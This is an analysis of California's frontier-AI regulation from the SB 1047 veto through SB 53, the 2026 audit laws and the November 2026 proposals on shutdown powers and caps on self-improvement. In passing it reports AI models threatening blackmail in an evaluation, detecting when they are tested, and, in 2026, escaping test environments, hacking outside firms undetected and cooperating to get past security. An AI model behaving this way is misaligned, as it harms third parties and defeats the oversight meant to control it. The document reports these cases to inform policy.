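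The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes since July and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The most important were these:

| Subject | After the July committee hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A covered company's foundation models, unless it explained why some posed no material catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
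| Revenue test | $100 million for any duties | $500 million for the main duties |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changing the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the department's advice |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
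| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Removing the audits was the clearest departure from the report. The Working Group had treated outside assessment as essential because developers cannot find every risk in their own models and have a commercial interest in the results. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likened relying solely on companies' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. The committee delayed the audit requirement until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. The signed law requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not clearly require them to use any.

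A year later, Newsom signed a partial replacement, SB 813, which lets the state establish independent organisations to assess AI systems. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it put one of the Working Group's main recommendations into law. The scheme is voluntary, so developers can still avoid an outside assessment.

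The whistleblower rules also became narrower than the report's reasoning suggested. The group had pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and that legislators could protect people who reported such risks in good faith. SB 53 does protect reports of serious danger as well as of violations, but its special protections now cover only employees who work on critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

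Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards. The July text would have required companies to report such a theft to the state within 15 days. Under the final law, a company may not have to report it until someone has been hurt or killed, when the warning is much less useful.

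The Public Press also noted that the state cannot demand to see what a company has redacted from its published framework. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full version of a safety protocol on request. Without audits or access to redacted passages, California has to trust companies on much that it can't verify.

### Compute plus revenue

SB 53 took its threshold of 10^26 operations from SB 1047, not from the Working Group. The threshold works somewhat like the first filter that the group had been willing to accept, since a large developer above it must then assess what its models can do. But the developer does this assessment itself, and the law has no way to cover a dangerous model that the filter misses.

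In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Working Group's doubts about compute and explained that Wiener had agreed to add the revenue requirement "in response to these concerns". The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

This does not follow. The group mainly worried that compute might miss risky models built efficiently. A company had to meet both tests to be covered, so adding the revenue test could only remove companies from the bill, not bring in models that compute had missed. The committee's other reason, sparing startups, makes more sense, though it conflicts with the group's warning that small organisations can build risky models.

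The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the Working Group's warning about company size in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. The groups argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size" and gave DeepSeek as their example.

The letter describes the report correctly, but its example doesn't fit its proposal. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a thirtieth of the compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered it whatever the company's revenue. The letter also overstated the exclusion of small companies. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold for the main duties but also imposed basic duties on frontier developers below it, whom the July version had left out completely. At the price DeepSeek paid for computing, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million. A startup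 with wealthy investors could pay for that before earning any revenue, and it would now have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model.

### Models trained below the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to the model. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. Without this rule, developers could have avoided the law by moving computing power from the first stage of training to later ones, as many were already doing for technical reasons.

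A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that makes small changes to another company's enormous open model is therefore not a frontier developer. That protects small firms, but it seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer because neither reached the threshold alone.

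The law also does not mention the computing power used to train a larger "teacher" model or to run a finished model, so distilled models can stay far below the threshold.

Most of the law doesn't apply to a model that stays below 10^26 operations, even if a large frontier developer built it. The developer doesn't have to include the model in its safety framework or publish a report when releasing it. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models but doesn't require it. The whistleblower rules are an exception because they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

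SB 53 therefore requires no release report for most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, which the company trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Under the July version, by contrast, a company became a "large developer" by training a single model above the threshold (and, after the committee's amendments, earning enough revenue). Its safety protocol then had to explain how it excluded any of its foundation models and why they posed no material catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had trained one model above 10^26 operations, it would have had to include its smaller models or justify leaving them out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September change as "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold".

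The July bill also required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly if the office found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not extend the law to those developers on its own. Later amendments removed the requirement to send a proposal and the Attorney General's power to change the definitions.

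These two provisions addressed Newsom's worry about small models more than anything in SB 1047 did, although the first applied only to large developers and the second only produced advice. Both were dropped before he signed the bill.

### Who shaped the final text

The report's influence is clearest in the July rewrite of SB 53. The bill's findings copied the report's language, Wiener cited its recommendations when he announced the changes, and the review of definitions used its three tests from the start. The report's leaders, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, gave the law a modest joint endorsement in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), writing that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

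The September changes owe much more to the bill's opponents, as the committee's explanation shows. The revenue test is a partial exception, since it began with a proposal by Anthropic, the one major developer that publicly supported the bill. The business groups that opposed the bill had asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, but the law has no such period.

The contribution of Newsom's office is harder to identify. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. In the signing announcement, Wiener thanked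 the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". He had complained that this did not happen with SB 1047.

Newsom's office took part in the process while legislators removed the audits and the provisions covering smaller models, and he signed the resulting bill. The public record does not show whether his office asked for either change. If he had still considered the omission of small models a strong enough reason to reject a bill, his staff could have asked legislators to keep the July provisions.

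Both sides treated the report as an authority and quoted the parts that supported their positions. The committee cited it to support audits, while business groups cited it to oppose the revenue test and to support keeping sensitive details secret. Because the report did not endorse any bill or propose a threshold, legislators could depart from it considerably and still describe the law as building on it.

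### Whether SB 53 answers the veto

In his letter to the Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the Working Group report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. He expected the law to give Californians "greater confidence" that companies were developing and deploying frontier models responsibly. He also welcomed a provision that lets developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves one. In his office's announcement, he said the state could protect the public while the AI industry thrived, and that SB 53 "strikes that balance".

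In the letter, Newsom did not mention the compute threshold, smaller models, high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data. He therefore did not explain why he now accepted a compute threshold.

SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's criticism of whom SB 1047 covered. It is still based on size and concerns only catastrophic risk, and none of his three criteria affects whether it applies. Of the four test systems discussed earlier, it covers the same two as SB 1047, the very large chatbot and the very large internal model, and leaves out the résumé screener and the hospital triage tool. A developer must state a frontier model's intended uses when it releases the model, but its duties do not depend on how risky those uses are.

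In finding (n), the California Legislature acknowledged the gap, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had made a similar prediction about small models in 2024 and treated it as a reason to reject a bill about large ones. SB 53 leaves the problem for later, as some supporters of SB 1047 had suggested.

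By the veto message's reasoning, SB 53 should be more likely than SB 1047 to create a false sense of security, because it leaves out the same small models and does less about the large ones.

SB 53 better addresses Newsom's complaint about stringent standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener left out of the new bill, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits and the penalties tied to computing costs. A company that uses a very large model for simple tasks still has to comply, but it mostly has to describe its safety work and do what it said it would. The yearly review also partly meets Newsom's demand that rules adapt.

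A good defence of SB 53 starts from these lighter duties. A crude threshold burdens harmless models above it and misses dangerous ones below it, but the first problem matters less when the burden is light. Under SB 1047, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had to pay for an audit and maintain a way to shut the model down. Under SB 53, the developer has to publish documents that most leading companies were already publishing, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer far less.

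Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter of support, which the committee also reproduced. The company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomed the room this approach left for experimentation, although it too listed the definition of a frontier model among its concerns. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* described disclosure as a source of the information that later AI policy will need, and Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy".

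This probably explains the industry's milder reaction. Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased that the law offered a route to alignment with federal rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Trade groups that include some of these companies had still asked for a veto. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gave a less flattering reason for the companies' approval, that the bill had been tailored to suit them.

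Critics can reply that lighter duties reduce the burden of mistakenly covering a harmless model but do nothing about a dangerous model that the law misses. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to human survival, also objected that the duties had become too weak even for the models the law does cover. She told the Public Press that theft of a model's weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" whether or not anyone has yet been hurt.

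The defence also supports a lower threshold than the one California chose. If publishing a framework and a few summaries is a small burden, the state could have required it of more companies, as the Working Group's idea of a simple first filter implies. The European Union already requires more than disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's legislators instead made the duties lighter, kept the threshold at 10^26 and restricted the main duties to companies with large revenues.

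Another difficulty is that nearly all the evidence SB 53 is supposed to generate will be about models above the threshold. The law defines a critical safety incident as one involving a frontier model, so even the reports it invites from the public do not formally cover smaller ones. In finding (n), the Legislature promises to reconsider if smaller models become dangerous, but it would have to learn of that danger mostly from other sources.

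## The demand for evidence before mandatory rules, and how California's position moved

In his veto message, Newsom refused to settle for a law that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He added that any framework for regulating AI had to keep pace with the technology.

On a strict reading of Newsom's demand for evidence, the state should impose mandatory duties only after someone has observed the harm, or something close to it. On a looser reading, measured trends towards danger are enough. The word "trajectory" fits the looser reading because it refers to where AI is heading. Newsom's agreement that the state should not wait for a catastrophe fits it too, but his praise for work on "demonstrable risks" is closer to the strict reading. He never said what finding would be enough to justify mandatory rules.

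The two parts of the premise also conflict, because studying a technology takes time. The experts finished their report eight and a half months after the veto. Newsom signed SB 53 three and a half months later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after the veto. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold in fifteen months. An analysis of the models of September 2024 would have been badly out of date before any law based on it took effect.

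### The evidence dilemma

Policy researchers call this problem the evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes it as a government's choice between responding too early, which may entrench policies that don't work, and delaying, which may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Once companies and officials have organised their work around a rule, keeping it is easier than agreeing on a new one. The threshold of 10^26 operations became entrenched in this way. President Biden's executive order used it before reasoning models changed how developers spend computing power, and California and New York both wrote it into law after those models had exposed its weaknesses.

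Delaying rules can allow harm that lawmakers can't always undo. If a developer releases a dangerous model openly, for example, nobody can recall the copies. California also had no comparable safety law for frontier models in 2025, when SB 1047 would ordinarily have taken effect.

Waiting to pass a law makes sense if the expected improvement in the law outweighs the expected harm in the meantime. That is more likely if a bad law would be hard to repeal and if the delay will produce new information. SB 1047 reduced the risk of getting stuck with a bad law by requiring annual updates to its compute thresholds. Newsom commissioned some research when he vetoed the bill, which could provide new information.

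### Indefinite delay and the case for disclosure

A demand for evidence can postpone any rule indefinitely if nobody says what evidence would be enough. This is a particular danger in AI because each new generation of models makes earlier studies look dated, so opponents of regulation can always ask for a study of the latest models. For catastrophic risks, the most convincing evidence would come only once a catastrophe had happened.

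AI companies also hold much of the best evidence, including test results and records of what their models do internally, and without a law they can decide what to publish. A company could therefore oppose a rule for lack of evidence while withholding the relevant evidence. The Working Group had this kind of problem in mind when it discussed the tobacco industry.

Lawmakers could avoid endless delay by deciding in advance which findings would justify which duties. They would not have to act on every danger somebody can imagine. For example, a law could require an outside audit before release if tests showed that a model could substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon. Newsom set no such condition in 2024, but many AI companies' own safety frameworks take roughly this approach, requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability.

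Disclosure laws are another way to ease the dilemma. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 aims to do this by producing more evidence about AI risks, which can inform later policies. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents needs less justification than a ban on releasing a model, because it does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. If the reports reveal serious problems, legislators have better grounds for stricter rules.

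The approach depends on companies disclosing the right information. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) complained that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, understate threats and leave out important information, including about models that had gone rogue. He gave no figures for how often this happens, but developers clearly have an incentive to do it.

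A disclosure law can also become a new reason to delay stricter rules. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill on workplace software partly to see first how the privacy agency's weaker rules worked. An opponent of mandatory AI audits could have made the same argument about SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.

### What researchers learned in the months after the veto

By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues could cite much stronger evidence of risk, including biological risk, than Newsom had when he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions, and OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

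Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024 that the hardest steps in making a biological weapon take place outside the model. The virology result is relevant to that argument because a model that can explain why an experiment failed may help with some of those steps. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so the test didn't show that a beginner with o3 could make a weapon.

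Other findings were about control. In a scenario Anthropic invented for an evaluation, a model threatened to blackmail engineers by exposing their affairs, according to the CalMatters article republished by Pasadena Now. The article also mentioned an assessment that found frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

That last finding complicates the demand for evidence before regulation. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which makes reassuring results weaker evidence of safety. Alarming results can mislead too, because researchers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour.

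Scott Singer, one of the Working Group report's lead writers, told CalMatters that the findings did not indicate an immediate risk but showed how fast the technology was moving. This is close to what Newsom had asked for, since the findings described a trajectory and came from observation. In a later order, Newsom described the report as resting on "empirical, science-based analysis". On the looser reading of his premise, California had its evidence by the summer of 2025, and the resulting law relied mainly on disclosure.

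### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the evidence began to include events outside the laboratory. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) reported for CalMatters that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom said that some of this hacking had gone "undetected for months" and that agents had sometimes worked together to get past companies' security. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

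By November the governor's office was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

These incidents are better evidence of some risks than others. The hacking showed that developers could lose control of advanced models during their own tests and fail to notice for a long time. Before 2026, sceptics could reasonably call that risk speculative. The order is much vaguer about biological weapons. It does not say how close anyone came to making one, or whether AI gave them help they could not have found elsewhere.

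The hacking also did not confirm Newsom's 2024 prediction about smaller models. The incidents CalMatters described involved agents from two leading developers, among the companies SB 1047 was written to regulate. Companies and journalists watch these developers most closely, so similar problems with obscure models could have gone unreported.

### SB 53's first year

Singer and colleagues published their assessment of SB 53 on 10 November 2026. They wrote that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns" since the law passed. Their examples included models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They expected such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improved.

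They called the law a "critical first step" and noted that it had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But they thought California needed to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. They saw the choice of which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices that could shape regulation for years.

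Singer, a lead writer of the Working Group report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, were assessing an approach they had helped to devise. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. The writers' praise for the general approach is therefore weaker evidence than their list of what was missing.

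SB 53's main weakness in its first year was its definition of a critical safety incident. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

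Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills, and the model escapes and breaks into another firm's database. If nobody is hurt and the model never deceives its developer, SB 53 might not require the company to report this, even though the law was supposed to produce this kind of evidence. SB 1047 might have required a report, since its list of incidents included a model acting without a user's request.

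In the September order, Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently reported. The request suggests the state doubted that SB 53 already covered them. The first year therefore only partly supports the argument that disclosure laws fill the gap in evidence. California did get better evidence, but its own law might not have required anyone to report the incidents that most affected its policy.

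### Two audit laws and an executive order

Newsom signed two laws on outside auditing in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for the state to approve "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which can assess AI systems and models for risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and reporting.

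Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an AI developer to undergo an audit. A developer can volunteer for one under SB 813, and Moses explains that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if someone later sues over harm. This gives companies a modest reason to take part. AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors, and Moses gives 2029 as the starting date for its registry.

The two laws still matter for the evidence problem because standards and a registry could help create a profession of qualified auditors. The shortage of such auditors had been an obstacle to the audits proposed in SB 53.

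In the order of 18 September, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to publish application rules and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, and to finish its preparatory work on auditor registration by 1 December 2027. He also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him, with help from national experts, on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing approved outside evaluators inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
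- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already had to produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organisation would check continually
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident

The order imposed none of these on companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not yet require one.

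### The November 2026 recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

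*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, a task that SB 53 leaves to each company. Independent organisations would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

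The agency also wanted the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that each model could build a better one faster than people could check the results. In the Transformer newsletter *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mentioned new evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and, less dramatically, at OpenAI. They added that some people thought full recursive self-improvement could happen as early as the following summer.

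The hacking incidents had already happened when the agency proposed wider reporting, but no company had announced a model that could design its successor entirely without people. California was now considering a cap based on where the technology seemed to be heading. That would meet the looser version of Newsom's evidence test but fail the strict one.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was surprised to find what he described as a ban on recursive self-improvement on page six of the report. His description is stronger than the one the governor's office gave, because a power to impose a cap bans nothing until someone uses it. Bullock praised the report in comments collected in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), but noted that it left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. Those details could determine whether the system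 works, because verifiers who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

### Which developers and harms the proposals cover

Newsom's office announced the proposals as "baseline standards for all AI developers". Taken literally, this would end the size threshold. The maker of a small résumé screener would have to meet the same state standards as OpenAI and pay for independent testing at every stage of development.

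The agency probably didn't intend this. In his order, Newsom had asked about frontier models and large frontier developers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation to count any company that invests heavily in AI research and development as a "large frontier developer", regardless of revenue. There would be little point in changing that category if the new rules applied equally to everyone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project likewise described the report as fixing the scope of existing state laws.

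AVERI's description of the proposed spending test allows two readings. The test might replace only SB 53's revenue requirement, so a company would still need to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This would bring in a well-funded laboratory that had trained such a model but had nothing to sell. Alternatively, high research spending might be enough, even without a model above the compute threshold.

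The second version would be a much bigger change because it could cover a company that kept all its training runs below the compute threshold, as Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models. A spending test would also avoid one of the Working Group's objections to ordinary measures of company size, because it wouldn't count a large firm's employees or income outside AI.

Neither version would do much about the smaller, specialised models Newsom originally cited. A university team could build a dangerous biological model on a modest budget, and a startup could distil a large open model into a small one. Unless the detailed rules cover these cases separately, the proposals will still concentrate on big developers.

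The recommendations also concentrate on catastrophic harm. Newsom's office cited the risk of catastrophe to justify the cap on self-improvement and the broader oversight, and Hashim and colleagues took the shutdown power to apply when catastrophe was imminent. Wider incident reporting would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. It would cover events in which nobody died, but mainly because they could be warnings of something worse.

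AB 1405 has a wider purpose, because its registry covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. These auditors might examine a hiring tool as well as a frontier model. But other laws would have to impose the duties to avoid discrimination or protect privacy.

### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

Several of the recommendations revive duties that Newsom rejected in 2024, and some go further:

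| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Agency's proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer writes and follows its own framework | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | None required | Independent testing from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown |
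| Incident reports | Included autonomous behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm | Loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed | More kinds of incidents |
| AI that designs its successor | No specific limit | No specific limit | State power to impose a cap |

SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction, so the state would have had some power to act in an emergency. An agency that can issue its own order could act faster, but a mistaken order could do damage before a court reviewed it. Companies that had built products on the affected model would lose the service immediately.

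SB 1047's standards were more flexible for companies than those the agency now proposes. A developer could have argued that its own protocol showed reasonable care. Under a state minimum standard, it would have to comply even if it preferred another method. But SB 1047 also expressly barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new standards could amount to a similar ban, depending on how the Legislature writes them.

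### Objections from industry and questions of feasibility

The companies were less united than in 2024. Kuang reported that several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower AI development. But it is easier for a company to support a slowdown in principle than to let an outside authority stop its own model. Moses expected some form of shutdown authority to pass, but observed that AI laboratories tend to oppose such government powers.

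Some of the old objections to SB 1047 apply more strongly to the new proposals. In 2024, critics argued that the bill would discourage companies from investing in large models or sharing open-source software, according to KQED. State-set standards and continuous testing would probably cost more than an annual audit. A developer that releases a model openly cannot promise to shut down every copy, so a shutdown rule without SB 1047's exception for such copies could effectively ban open release.

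The same problem raises doubts about the phrase "kill switch". Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reported for KPBS that creating one might not be technically feasible. A company can stop its own servers, but it may not be able to stop a stolen copy or a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computers. Bullock had also expected the idea to be "kind of silly", but he thought the agency had useful things to say about how emergency powers should work. In its November summary, the state referred to verified containment plans, a more realistic goal than a single switch.

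Mandatory audits depend on people who can do them well. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. If the state requires audits before good methods exist, companies may receive certificates that mean little.

Binding requirements also carry a legal risk. Moses warned that a federal Justice Department task force already targeting California's AI laws would oppose them. State legislators could spend years defending even careful work in court.

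### A reversal, or evidence at last?

Kuang called Newsom's September order a "change of tune" and noted that some of its measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed. The description seems fair with respect to the duties, since Newsom had rejected a bill with a shutdown requirement and annual audits, signed a successor with neither, and then asked how to require both.

Newsom gave a different account in the order. He said he had convened experts in 2024, received their analysis in 2025 and signed a law based on it, and that new incidents had then revealed the need for more. By this account, he asked for evidence before strict rules and acted once he had it. Nick Maduros, the secretary of the Government Operations Agency, likewise said in November that recent events had made the need for more oversight clear.

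This defence works best if heavier duties need stronger evidence. Under that principle, the tests of 2024 and 2025 could justify disclosure, and the real intrusions of 2026 could justify mandatory oversight. The principle is reasonable, explains the order of events fairly well, and fits Newsom's remark in 2024 that rules should adapt as the technology changes.

But it doesn't fully explain why the audits were dropped. The Working Group had already made the case for outside evaluation in the analysis Newsom requested, published in June 2025, without relying on a hacking incident. Newsom still signed SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits, so the law followed only part of that analysis.

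Politics had also changed by 2026. Kuang described growing public alarm, including a panic after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill all humans". She also noted that Newsom was a likely candidate for president in 2028, and he used the issue to criticise Donald Trump. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the change in California's position came from the evidence alone, but it does not show that Newsom was insincere, because public alarm can follow from good evidence.

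Newsom's position on whom to regulate changed much less. In 2024 he objected most strongly to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. Two years later he was reconsidering the duties he had rejected, but the state still directed them mainly at the largest developers.

### What had become law by December 2026

Most of the new proposals were still only proposals in early December:

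| Measure | Status | Duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information and report certain incidents |
| SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | None, since audits are voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | None to undergo an audit |
| September executive order | In effect | None, since it directs state agencies |
| Agency's November report | Published | None |
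| New AI safety bills | Proposed or being drafted | None unless they become law |

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the agency's recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Wolffe mentioned two relevant proposals, a bill by Senator Josh Becker to "pace" AI development and one by McNerney to set safety standards and make evaluations mandatory. CBS News also reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was backing a bill to slow the technology's progress (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

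Hashim and colleagues suggested that a pacing law might limit the share of a company's computing power that it uses for research and development. The state would then be restricting compute itself, so the law would not have to assume that a model trained with more compute was more dangerous.

Newsom planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for these laws before the Legislature passed them. He would have liked a special session, which could bring the laws into force sooner. California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and urgent bills need a two-thirds vote. But the new Legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, and Wolffe thought the decision on calling a session would more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

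Becerra called the agency's report "a starting point that I will build on". He said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.
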